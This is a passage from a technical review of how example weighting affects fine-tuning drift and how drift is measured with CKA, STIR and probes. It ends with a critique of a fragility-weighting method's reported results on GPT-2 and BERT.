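The one-parameter model can't fit both groups because no single value of θ suits both. A model with two parameters, one for each group and both starting at 0, can. With any nonzero weights, long training brings the near group's parameter to 1 and the far group's to 3, at a distance of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16 from the checkpoint.

The weights change only how fast the model learns each group of examples. In plain gradient descent with small steps, a group's remaining error shrinks in proportion to e^(−wt), where w is the group's weight and t is the training time. The table gives the model's distance from the pretrained checkpoint during training.

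| Training time | Weight 0.75 on near group | Equal weights | Weight 0.75 on far group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.90 | 3.02 |
| 20 | 3.14 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At time 1, favouring the far group nearly doubles the drift compared with favouring the near group. By time 20 the difference has almost gone. (Adam would remove it from the start in this example, because it rescales each parameter's gradient separately and each parameter here serves only one group. In a real network, most parameters serve many examples.)

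Large neural networks are often overparameterised, which means they have enough parameters to fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether example weights still matter in such networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

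The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the weighted models, because each of their labels was a majority vote over nine runs, which reduces random variation. Even so, a 256-fold change in weight seems to have affected the labels about as little as a change of random seed.

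The standard loss explains much of this. For two labels, it is close to e^(−m) once the margin m is large. Multiplying it by 256 gives

256 × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − 5.5))

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by 5.5. When margins are around 2, that is a huge change. But the loss never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the margins up, and a shift of 5.5 eventually becomes small beside them.

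If a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, gradient descent on this loss turns its boundary towards the one with the largest gap to the closest examples. Example weights don't change which boundary that is. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of an example, and extra copies in the same place do not move the boundary with the largest gap.

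Training approaches that boundary slowly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows that the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so squaring the number of steps only halves the difference. Giving the largest weights to examples with small margins can speed this up, which is some support for favouring examples near the decision boundary. If no boundary separates the data, the weights do affect where training ends, as in the one-parameter model.

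### Weights that change during training

Many methods update their weights during training, and *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers these too. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. In the paper's proof for linear models with squared loss, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, and a weight changes the multiple but not the direction. Training can therefore change the model's parameters only by combinations of the n input vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that training can reach fits all n examples, so every weighting that brings the training loss to zero produces the same model.

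Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. Ordinary training, training with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worse-fitted group all reached the same parameters. They extend the result to very wide networks, and guarantee convergence if the example weights settle over time and stay above zero.

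In this setting, reweighting cannot reduce drift in the long run, because the end point depends only on the checkpoint and the training examples. The result is weaker with the usual classification loss, because a linear model's parameters grow without limit. Different weightings still lead to the same final direction, but the distance from the checkpoint never settles to a final value.

### What restores the effect

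Deleting examples does change the end point of training. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the network labelled fewer test images as that class, and reweighting the loss did not correct the imbalance. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) improved results on rare groups by discarding common examples, after giving the rare ones more weight had failed. In a short run, an example with a weight of 0.001 has almost the same effect as one with a weight of 0, but with enough training the model fits the first and may never fit the second.

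Regularisation can also help, but only if it is strong. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored part of the effect of example weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues tested a penalty on the squared distance from the starting point. With a coefficient of 0.1, their three methods still reached the same solution. With a coefficient of 10, they reached different solutions, but the training loss no longer fell to zero. According to their theory, this trade-off is unavoidable, because a penalty too weak to worsen the fit to the training data leaves the example weights with almost no influence on the final model.

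Changing the loss can also keep the effect of weights from fading as margins grow. Wang and colleagues replaced the exponential tail e^(−m), where m is the margin, with one that falls like 1/m. A weight w then gives w/m = 1/(m/w), which rescales the margin instead of shifting it. On two image datasets, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy (the standard loss) by up to 9% in test accuracy. However, ordinary fine-tuning rarely uses such a loss.

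Early stopping is the most relevant remedy for language models. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) fine-tuned BERT on the sentence pairs of MNLI, where a model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut to predict the label "contradiction". The study divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether such a word appeared, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Its method, group DRO, keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest loss.

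| Fine-tuning method | Worst-group accuracy, trained to convergence | Worst-group accuracy, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 66.4% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, group DRO had slightly lower average accuracy, at 81.4% against 82.8%. A stronger penalty on the parameters worked well for the image models but did not help BERT.

With early stopping, weights affect what a model learns, but they don't necessarily improve it. In a separate comparison, Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples equally from all six groups, which is equivalent on average to using fixed weights. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in either figure. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so each one appeared about 23 times as often as usual. The researchers suspect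 that this overemphasised the rare group.

### Runs of a few epochs

Fine-tuning usually stops long before example weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, a task that typically takes three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, so the number of epochs could differ under Adam, but the effect of the weights also faded under Adam in their image experiments.

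Example weights can still affect a model after it has fit the training set. In all of Byrd and Lipton's experiments, models trained with different weights began to converge towards one another long after they had reached perfect training accuracy. A model that gets every training review right after three epochs may therefore still depend heavily on the weights.

Example weights can quickly change the order in which a model learns different classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network with Adam on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With more weight on the rare digits, all four improved together by step 70.

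Weighting examples also affects recent language models within a single epoch. In *DataFlex* (2026), Liang, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100,000 instructions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. Compared with ordinary training, a weighting scheme that favours high-loss examples raised accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 39.4% to 42.9% for Mistral-7B and from 31.9% to 45.3% for Llama-3.2-3B.

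The benefit was inconsistent. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same scheme raised the score on an easy science test from 60.7% to 61.4% but lowered an instruction-following score from 9.4% to 8.0%. Still, weights can clearly matter in a run of this length.

SALMAN, FLOW and ordinary fine-tuning could therefore still differ in drift after a few epochs, even if the theory about end points holds. But the difference may be temporary, as in the two-parameter model, where favouring the near group only delayed most of the movement. Measuring drift at several points in a longer run would show whether the gap closes. Comparing models at the same unweighted training loss would show whether one stayed closer to the checkpoint because it had learned less.

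## How is drift from the checkpoint measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

To test whether one set of example weights keeps a model closer to its checkpoint than another, researchers need a numerical measure of drift. They can compare the fine-tuned model and the checkpoint by their parameters, their output probabilities, their internal representations, or how much a simple classifier can learn from those representations, but these measures can disagree. Cheng and colleagues base their claim about drift on representation similarity, which can change a lot for trivial reasons and can stay almost the same when the model has changed in important ways.

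### Parameters, outputs and probes

Parameter distance is the easiest measure to compute. One subtracts each parameter's value at the checkpoint, θ₀, from its value after fine-tuning, θ, and takes the length of the result:

‖θ − θ₀‖ = √[Σ (θ_j − θ₀_j)²]

The Euclidean distance between the fine-tuned parameters and the checkpoint can be computed without data, but it can be a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and both are 1 at the checkpoint. Changing a to 2 and b to 0.5 moves the parameters by 1.12 and leaves every output the same. Changing both to 1.1 moves them by only 0.14 but raises every output by 21%.

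KL divergence compares output probabilities. If the checkpoint gives each possible output y a probability P(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it Q(y), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The order matters. If the checkpoint says "positive" with a probability of 0.80 and the fine-tuned model with 0.95, the divergence is 0.14 in this direction and 0.09 in the other. (To measure drift, one keeps the input fixed and changes the model, the reverse of Cheng and colleagues' test of fragile examples.)

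For a language model, researchers average the KL divergence over many positions in a text, so the result depends on the text. A model fine-tuned on film reviews may have drifted a lot on reviews and very little on legal documents, so the choice of text matters when using KL divergence to predict forgetting. Many classifiers can't be measured this way, because developers add the output layer when they fine-tune the model. BERT's checkpoint, for example, has no output for "positive" or "negative", so there is no earlier distribution to compare with.

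A probe is a small classifier, usually logistic regression, that a researcher trains on a model's representations without changing the model. Suppose a probe on the checkpoint's last layer can tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones 90% of the time, and a new probe on the fine-tuned model's last layer can do so only 60% of the time. Fine-tuning has then removed most of the easily readable information about tense from that layer. Such results are easy to interpret, but each probe covers only one property, and a model may carry information that it never uses. The result also depends on whether the researcher trains a new probe after fine-tuning or reuses the old one, since an old probe can fail just because the information has moved to other dimensions.

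### How CKA works

Centred kernel alignment avoids choosing a property in advance. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in 2019, and the linear version has become the standard one. It starts from two tables of numbers, X for the checkpoint and Y for the fine-tuned model. Each row is one input and each column is one dimension of the layer's representation. After subtracting each column's mean, so that every column averages zero, one computes

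CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent calculation that is easier to interpret. Taking the dot product of each pair of rows in X gives a matrix K, which records how similar each pair of inputs is in the checkpoint. Doing the same with Y gives a matrix L for the fine-tuned model. CKA is the cosine similarity between K and L, with each matrix read as one long list of numbers. It therefore compares the patterns of similarity among the inputs in the two models, so X and Y can have different numbers of columns.

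With one-dimensional representations, CKA is just the squared correlation. Take three inputs that the checkpoint represents as 1, 0 and −1:

| Checkpoint | Fine-tuned model | Calculation | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0, −2) | 4² / (2 × 8) | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (2, −1, −1) | 3² / (2 × 6) | 0.75 |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, −2, 1) | 0² / (2 × 6) | 0 |

In the top row, fine-tuning has doubled every value, which leaves the pattern intact. In the middle row, it has merged two of the inputs and kept the third apart. In the bottom row, the two inputs that were furthest apart now have the same representation.

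CKA does not change if fine-tuning rotates all the representations together or multiplies them all by the same number, but either change can affect the model's output. Suppose one dimension holds a review's sentiment and another its length. Swapping the two leaves CKA at 1, but an unchanged next layer would then use length where it had used sentiment. Doubling the last layer's representations doubles the gap between the scores for two labels (if the scores have no constant term), which raises a probability of 0.80 to 0.94.

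CKA is also insensitive to small changes. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to study how system prompts affect a model's layers, shows that for small changes the drop in CKA grows at most with the square of the change's size. In one dimension, adding an uncorrelated change a tenth as large as the original representation lowers CKA only to 0.99. A change 30% as large lowers it to 0.92, and one equally large lowers it to 0.5.

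### STIR and its two directions

CKA also does not cover inputs outside the chosen set, including slightly altered versions of the inputs in it. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure for such altered inputs, called similarity through inverted representations (STIR). An invariance is a change of input that leaves a model's representation almost the same, and STIR estimates how many of one model's invariances another model shares.

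The calculation needs a reference model, m₁, and a target model, m₂. For each image x, Nanda and colleagues start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent until m₁ represents the new image x′ almost exactly as it represents x. To a person, x′ may look nothing like x. They then put both sets of images through m₂ and compare the results:

STIR(m₂ | m₁) = average of CKA(m₂(X), m₂(X′))

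where the average is over several sets X′. A score near 1 means that images which are interchangeable for m₁ are also interchangeable for m₂.

Swapping the two models can change the STIR score. Suppose a checkpoint represents both a review's sentiment and the film it is about, and fine-tuning for sentiment removes the information about the film. Any two reviews with the same representation in the checkpoint share a sentiment and a film, so they also match in the fine-tuned model, and STIR(fine-tuned | checkpoint) is high. But reviews that match in the fine-tuned model may be about different films, which the checkpoint represents differently, so STIR(checkpoint | fine-tuned) is lower.

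Nanda and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet18 image classifiers trained on the same CIFAR-10 images from different random starting points. Some had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the model misclassify them.

| Pair | CKA | STIR, one direction | STIR, other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605 | 0.562 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
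| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 | 0.509 |

The two ordinary models are nearly identical by CKA, but their lower STIR score indicates that they share only some of their invariances. Their predictions support the STIR score, since the models gave the same answer on the generated images 35% to 52% of the time, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained pair. But STIR scores depend on how the images are generated. When the researchers searched for images that matched in one model and differed as much as possible in the other, every pair of models scored below 0.1.

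Merlin, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *What Happens During Finetuning of Vision Transformers*, used the two directions to separate old invariances that a layer loses from new ones that it gains:

forgetting = 1 − STIR(fine-tuned | checkpoint)

learning = 1 − STIR(checkpoint | fine-tuned)

In the film-review example, forgetting is close to zero and learning is large. ("Forgetting" here is a kind of drift, since the formula involves no test of the model's abilities.)

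Researchers fine-tuned a 12-layer image model, pretrained on ImageNet, to classify CIFAR-10 images. The earliest layers hardly changed by CKA, but by STIR they lost and gained invariances about as much as the last layers did. In a second version of the model, trained to reconstruct images, STIR's measure of lost invariances rose steadily between layers 3 and 5, while its measure of gained invariances stayed level.

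Some of the invariances that seemed lost had moved to other layers. Invariances from layers 6 to 12 of the checkpoint most closely matched those in layers 4 to 8 of the fine-tuned classifier. Nearly all drift studies compare each layer only with the same layer in the checkpoint, so they can overstate how much a model has lost.

### Drift in BERT, GPT-2 and T5

Neerudu and colleagues used both measures to compare the checkpoints of three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 (a text-to-text model from Google), with versions fine-tuned on GLUE, a collection of English tasks that includes SST-2, MNLI and RTE. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves and downloaded fine-tuned versions of BERT.

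At each layer, the token vectors of each sentence were averaged into one vector of 768 numbers. A set of 100 sentences then gave a table of 100 rows and 768 columns for the embedding layer and for each of the 12 layers above it. Comparing each table with the checkpoint's table for the same layer produced 13 CKA values per model and task.

Their version of STIR looks for similar inputs among the sentences in the test data instead of generating them as the original does, because gradient descent works on pixels but not directly on words. They repeated this on 20 random halves of each test set, or on 5,000 examples at a time for the largest one. The closest real sentence may not be very close, so even a model compared with itself could score below 1. The appendix also gives a formula that matches a sentence's representation in one model to another sentence's representation in the other model.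 Taken literally, the formula assumes that the two models use the same coordinates, which Nanda and colleagues' method does not. Cheng and colleagues, who report STIR alongside CKA, expand the acronym differently from its inventors.

Later layers changed most. On most datasets, similarity fell slowly through the early layers and faster towards the end. GPT-2's last layers changed more than BERT's, but fewer of its layers changed. T5's pattern was like BERT's but with larger drops, except that on some tasks its similarity rose again between layers 11 and 12.

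BERT and GPT-2 stayed closest to their checkpoints on RTE and WNLI (a test of which noun a pronoun refers to), probably because they had learned little. Both tasks have little training data, and BERT's accuracy on them was only 64% to 65%, against 93.5% on SST-2.

Neerudu and colleagues also trained a probe at every layer on the task's labels. Where CKA was lower, probe accuracy tended to differ more between the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model. So at least part of the change in the later layers concerned the task, presumably because fine-tuning had made the label easier to read there.

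### Too few inputs

A hundred sentences is a small number for vectors with 768 dimensions. With more columns than rows, almost any two tables have some pattern in common by chance, and ordinary CKA counts it as similarity. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated tables of random numbers. If both have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to

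CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

For 100 rows and 768 columns, the value is 768/869, or 0.88, even though the tables are unrelated. With 10,000 rows, it would be 0.07.

Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance level is lower. If 10 equally strong directions accounted for all the variation, the same formula would give about 0.09 for 100 sentences. The bias therefore makes drift look smaller than it is, by an amount that depends on the layer. It might also distort comparisons between layers if later layers vary along fewer directions.

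Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which stays near zero for unrelated tables. They also suggest recomputing the score after shuffling the rows of one table, so that its inputs no longer match those of the other. In their comparison of image models with magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA was equally high with the rows in the right order and shuffled, so the high score was not evidence of a shared response to the images.

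For image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA gave stable values with about 10 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and used 10,000 images for the linear version. Language data may need fewer or more examples, but researchers measuring drift can check this with little computation by repeating the calculation on different samples of sentences.

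Noise in only one of the two models instead lowers CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also has many dimensions of irrelevant noise. If the noise is strong, CKA falls to at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions that the original representation uses and P is now the number of inputs. With k = 4 and P = 100, this limit is about 0.2, even though a fine-tuned model with such noise would still contain everything the checkpoint did.

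### Outliers and dominant directions

A single input can have a similar effect. Suppose a checkpoint represents 100 reviews in one dimension, with the 50 positive ones at 1 and the 50 negative ones at −1. Fine-tuning moves one positive review from 1 to 11 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. CKA falls from 1 to 0.55, or to 0.16 if the review moves to 31. In both cases, every review is still on the correct side of zero, so a classifier with its threshold at zero makes the same 100 decisions as before.

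Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove that this happens in general and demonstrate it on an image classifier's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Moving one image's representation far enough away greatly lowered CKA. Shifting the representations of a group of images in a direction that kept the classes separate made CKA fall quickly towards zero, although a single linear classifier could still label both the original and the shifted versions with over 90% accuracy.

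They then trained networks to produce chosen CKA values while keeping the networks' outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% for the original classifier, 85.5% when the similarity between all layers was pushed as high as possible, and 85.4% when it was pushed as low as possible. They also made the grid of similarities between layers look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy falling by less than one percentage point.

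Ordinary training does not aim at a carrot, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. Moving whole classes apart is different, because that is much of what training a classifier involves. Imagine a layer with 50 unrelated features of equal strength, one of which is sentiment. Fine-tuning stretches the sentiment feature and leaves the other 49 exactly as they were:

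| Sentiment feature stretched by | CKA with the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| no limit | 0.14 |

A probe could still recover all 50 features in every row. The last value is close to the 0.15 that Cheng and colleagues report for the last layer of ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2. A model can therefore score that low without having lost anything, though this doesn't show that GPT-2 changed in the same way.

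If we start with the layer in which sentiment is stretched tenfold and erase the other 49 features completely, CKA between the layer before and after the erasure is 0.998. The formula in effect squares the strength of each direction, so the weaker ones have almost no influence on the score.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same problem in BERT. They removed directions from the last layer of a pretrained model, starting with those along which the representations varied least, and measured how well a probe could predict sentiment on SST-2. Their threshold for a detectable change was the typical distance between two BERT models pretrained from different random starting points. The CKA distance did not reach this threshold until they had removed 97% of the directions, by which time the probe's accuracy had fallen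 from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%).

An older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, did somewhat better. It rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, then sums the squared differences that remain. It reached its threshold when about 85% of the directions had been removed and the probe was at 70%.

### Do the scores track behaviour?

Ding and colleagues tested whether CKA is a good guide to the differences that training normally produces, using 100 BERT models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on MNLI with different random seeds. The models had similar in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on part of HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the shortcut "shared words mean that one sentence follows from the other" gives the wrong answer.

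The researchers took the model with the best HANS accuracy and measured its distance from each of the others, using only ordinary MNLI sentences. The rank correlation between these distances and the differences in HANS accuracy was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes, which is higher than one might expect from measures computed without HANS data. The correlations were weaker for smaller BERT models that also differed in pretraining. For CKA, they were 0.23 on a test of antonyms and 0.12 on a test of numerical reasoning, and Procrustes was no better overall.

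These distances are between the most successful fine-tuned model and the other fine-tuned models, so they do not show whether models closer to the checkpoint do better on HANS.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, compared 24 similarity measures on graph, language and image models, with six tests each. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Someone who wants a single score for a language model therefore has good reason to choose it. Its results for BERT on SST-2 are still uneven:

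| Test | Type of score | CKA's result |
|---|---|---|
| Are less similar models further apart in accuracy? | correlation | −0.06 |
| Do less similar models give more different output probabilities? | correlation | 0.48 |
| Can it separate models by how many random labels they trained on? | 1 is perfect | 0.59 |
| Can it separate models by how far they could rely on a planted shortcut? | 1 is perfect | 0.38 |
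| Are layers that are further apart less similar? | correlation | 0.96 |

The shortcut result is a concern for anyone using CKA to learn why a model generalises badly. Klabunde and colleagues trained models on data containing artificial clues that gave away the label to different degrees. CKA perfectly separated the resulting groups of image and graph models, but it separated the BERT groups poorly, and even the best of the 24 measures reached only 0.64 on BERT.

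### Reading a difference in CKA

The safest use of CKA is to compare training methods using the same checkpoint, layer, sentences, pooling and version of the formula. If several models trained with SALMAN weights, each from a different seed, all score higher than several trained without them, we can say that the weights better preserved the dominant pattern of similarities among those sentences. A single run of each method is much weaker evidence, because part of the gap may come from the seed.

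Even a reliable difference in CKA between two methods can have more than one cause. In the 50-feature example, stretching the sentiment feature fivefold instead of tenfold raises CKA from 0.21 to 0.40 but preserves no more information. Smaller steps or a shorter run could reduce the stretching, which is another reason to compare methods at the same unweighted training loss. Probes for properties unrelated to the task would show whether the model closer to the checkpoint had kept more information. Davari and colleagues advise using several similarity measures together and plotting the representations, which would also reveal a single outlier.

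A rise in CKA from 0.2 to 0.4 does not mean that a model is twice as close to its checkpoint. Comparing scores between papers is riskier still, because the number of sentences and the width of the layer both affect the score expected by chance. A fall in similarity from early to late layers of one model is easier to trust, since CKA does well on layer order in Klabunde and colleagues' tests. But a score near 1 in the early layers does not mean that they stayed the same, since Merlin and colleagues found changes in invariances there.

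Low similarity is also weak evidence of overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but not on new ones. CKA uses neither labels nor accuracy, so it cannot measure this gap directly. BERT models trained on random labels can only memorise them, which is an extreme case of overfitting, yet CKA separated these models from the others only moderately well.

Greater drift sometimes accompanies better generalisation. Merlin and colleagues found that, as their image classifier was fine-tuned, the later layers were furthest from the checkpoint in the early epochs, then moved partly back. Accuracy on heavily corrupted images, such as noisy or blurred ones, peaked at around the same time. Across epochs, that accuracy correlated with how unevenly forgetting was spread over the layers (0.78). The pattern held for several settings of plain stochastic gradient descent but not clearly for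 Adam, so it is not a general rule.

The GLUE models are a similar but weaker example. GPT-2's last layers drifted further than BERT's, yet GPT-2 was generally more robust to edited text. When Neerudu and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, GPT-2 kept 97% of its original accuracy and BERT kept 43%. GPT-2 started at 72% accuracy and BERT at 83%, so GPT-2 had less accuracy to lose, and the two models differ in many other ways. Still, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if the larger drift in GPT-2's last layers were a sign of overfitting.

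## What happened when fragile examples were given more weight?

Cheng and colleagues tested their fragility weights mainly on GPT-2. They fine-tuned it both normally and with more weight on examples with high SALMAN scores, then compared both versions with the pretrained checkpoint. At the last layer, the weighted version stayed closer to the checkpoint on all three tasks they measured, and it was at least as accurate on the two tasks with reported accuracy. The differences between the two versions range from large to almost nothing, and each seems to come from a single run per method.

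### From ranking to weights

Both weighting schemes sort the training examples by SALMAN score, which compares the distances between an example and its neighbours at the model's first and last layers. In the linear scheme, the weight falls evenly with rank, from about 1 for the most fragile example to about 0 for the most robust. Five examples would get weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Only the rank counts, so an example whose score is ten times the next highest gets hardly any extra weight. This is sensible because the score cubes the distance ratios and can become very large.

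The other scheme gives the most fragile 25% of examples a weight of 2. For the remaining examples, the weights fall from 1 to 0 in several smooth steps, with the most robust 5% at about 0. If we treat the fall as a straight line, the most fragile quarter holds about 59% of the total weight, compared with 44% in the linear scheme. The effective sample size is also about 59% of the full training set, compared with 75% in the linear scheme.

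The GPT-2 results probably come from the linear scheme, because Cheng and colleagues present the stepwise scheme alongside ROSE, a robust training method that they combined with their weights. They say they followed the fine-tuning protocol of Neerudu and colleagues, but neither paper gives the learning rate or the number of epochs. Cheng and colleagues also don't say whether they divided the weights by their mean.

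They cite two studies of image classifiers as grounds for favouring fragile examples, but neither tested the idea directly. In *SPADE*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021) scored images with an earlier version of the same distance ratio, then allowed larger alterations to the more vulnerable images during adversarial training. That changes the training inputs, whereas weighting an example leaves them as they are.

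Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, selected a layer to train and weighted all examples equally, so their study has little bearing on weighting fragile examples. They took adversarially trained image models and measured how much a harmful change to each layer's parameters, of up to 10% of their overall size, would raise the loss on adversarial images. They then used ordinary images to fine-tune only the layer with the smallest increase, and blended the old and new parameters. Accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar images rose by around 1.5% without any loss of adversarial robustness.

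### Accuracy and drift in GPT-2

The three tasks are SST-2 (film reviews), RTE (sentence pairs) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable). The table gives validation accuracy and, for layer 12 (the last layer), three measures of similarity to the checkpoint. Each cell lists the ordinary model first and the weighted model second.

| Task | Accuracy | CKA | STIR (fine-tuned given checkpoint) | STIR (checkpoint given fine-tuned) |
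|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.7468 → 0.7709 | 0.5612 → 0.7251 | 0.4691 → 0.7233 | 0.6819 → 0.7924 |
| SST-2 | 0.9231 → 0.9232 | 0.1459 → 0.2039 | 0.0533 → 0.0867 | 0.7504 → 0.7755 |
| RTE | "similar", no figures | 0.3458 → 0.3476 | 0.2858 → 0.3393 | 0.6131 → 0.6203 |

The two SST-2 accuracies are almost certainly the same result. The standard validation set has 872 reviews, so one more correct answer would raise accuracy by about 0.0011. An accuracy of 0.92317, from 805 correct answers, truncates to 0.9231 and rounds to 0.9232.

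On CoLA the gain is 2.4 percentage points, or about 25 of the 1,043 validation sentences. Neither model is very good at the task, since always answering "acceptable" would score about 69%. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of sentences alone. Testing both models on the same sentences cancels some of that error, but the random seed adds more, so the gain could be due to chance.

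About half of the CoLA validation sentences come from linguistics publications not used in the training set. Cheng and colleagues could have reported accuracy on these sentences separately as a small OOD test, but they give only the combined accuracy. They report no other test on text from an unfamiliar source.

The drift results vary a lot between tasks. Layer-12 CKA rose by 0.16 on CoLA, a substantial change on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.06 on SST-2, where both models remained very different from the checkpoint, and by only 0.002 on RTE. The clearest improvement on RTE was at layer 10, where CKA rose from 0.9028 to 0.9347. GPT-2 may be a poor choice for RTE, since the version that Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned got only 56.7% of the test questions right.

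Across layers 1 to 12 on the three tasks, the weighted model had the higher CKA in 31 of 36 comparisons, the same in one and a lower one in four. Three of the four drops were on CoLA. The largest was at layer 3, from 0.9856 to 0.9748, about ten times the size of the rise at layer 11.

The count of 31 out of 36 comes from only three independent comparisons, one per task, because the 12 comparisons for a task all involve the same two models and each layer builds on the one below. If the weights made no difference, all three would favour the weighted model at layer 12 one time in eight.

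Cheng and colleagues sum up these results as gains of "up to 54%" in CKA or STIR. The figure comes from a single STIR value, the one for CoLA at layer 12:

(0.7233 − 0.4691) / 0.4691 = 0.54

This is a relative gain, so it depends heavily on how low the ordinary model's score was. The same calculation for SST-2 gives 63%, even though STIR rose only from 0.0533 to 0.0867 and neither model shares many of the checkpoint's invariances in that direction. The largest relative gain in CKA is 40%, also on SST-2. I put more weight on the absolute changes, which are large only for CoLA.

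Cheng and colleagues did not test for forgetting, so it is unknown whether the weighted models kept more of GPT-2's earlier abilities, such as predicting ordinary text.

### Scores on edited text

Cheng and colleagues also examined how well the weighted models cope with edited text, using a score from Neerudu and colleagues:

robustness = 1 − (m_clean − m_edited) / m_clean = m_edited / m_clean

Here m is the model's accuracy on SST-2 or its Matthews correlation on CoLA, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. A model with 90% accuracy on clean reviews and 81% on edited ones scores 0.9. This score describes a whole model, while the SALMAN score ranks individual examples.

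There are eight kinds of edit. The "character" edit has a 10% chance of replacing each character, and the "gender" edit swaps words such as "him" and "her". The ordinary model again comes first in each cell.

| Edit | BERT, CoLA | BERT, SST-2 | GPT-2, CoLA | GPT-2, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop nouns | 0.18 → 0.29 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 0.10 → 0.47 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Drop verbs | 0.05 → 0.22 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.95 → 1.00 |
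| Drop first word | 0.48 → 0.70 | 0.98 → 1.01 | 0.75 → 0.91 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Drop last word | 0.34 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.78 | 0.99 → 1.01 |
| Swap words | 0.13 → 0.22 | 0.98 → 1.01 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| Add words | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 1.01 |
| Character | 0.14 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.86 → 1.02 |
| Gender | 0.95 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.96 → 1.14 | 1.01 → 0.99 |

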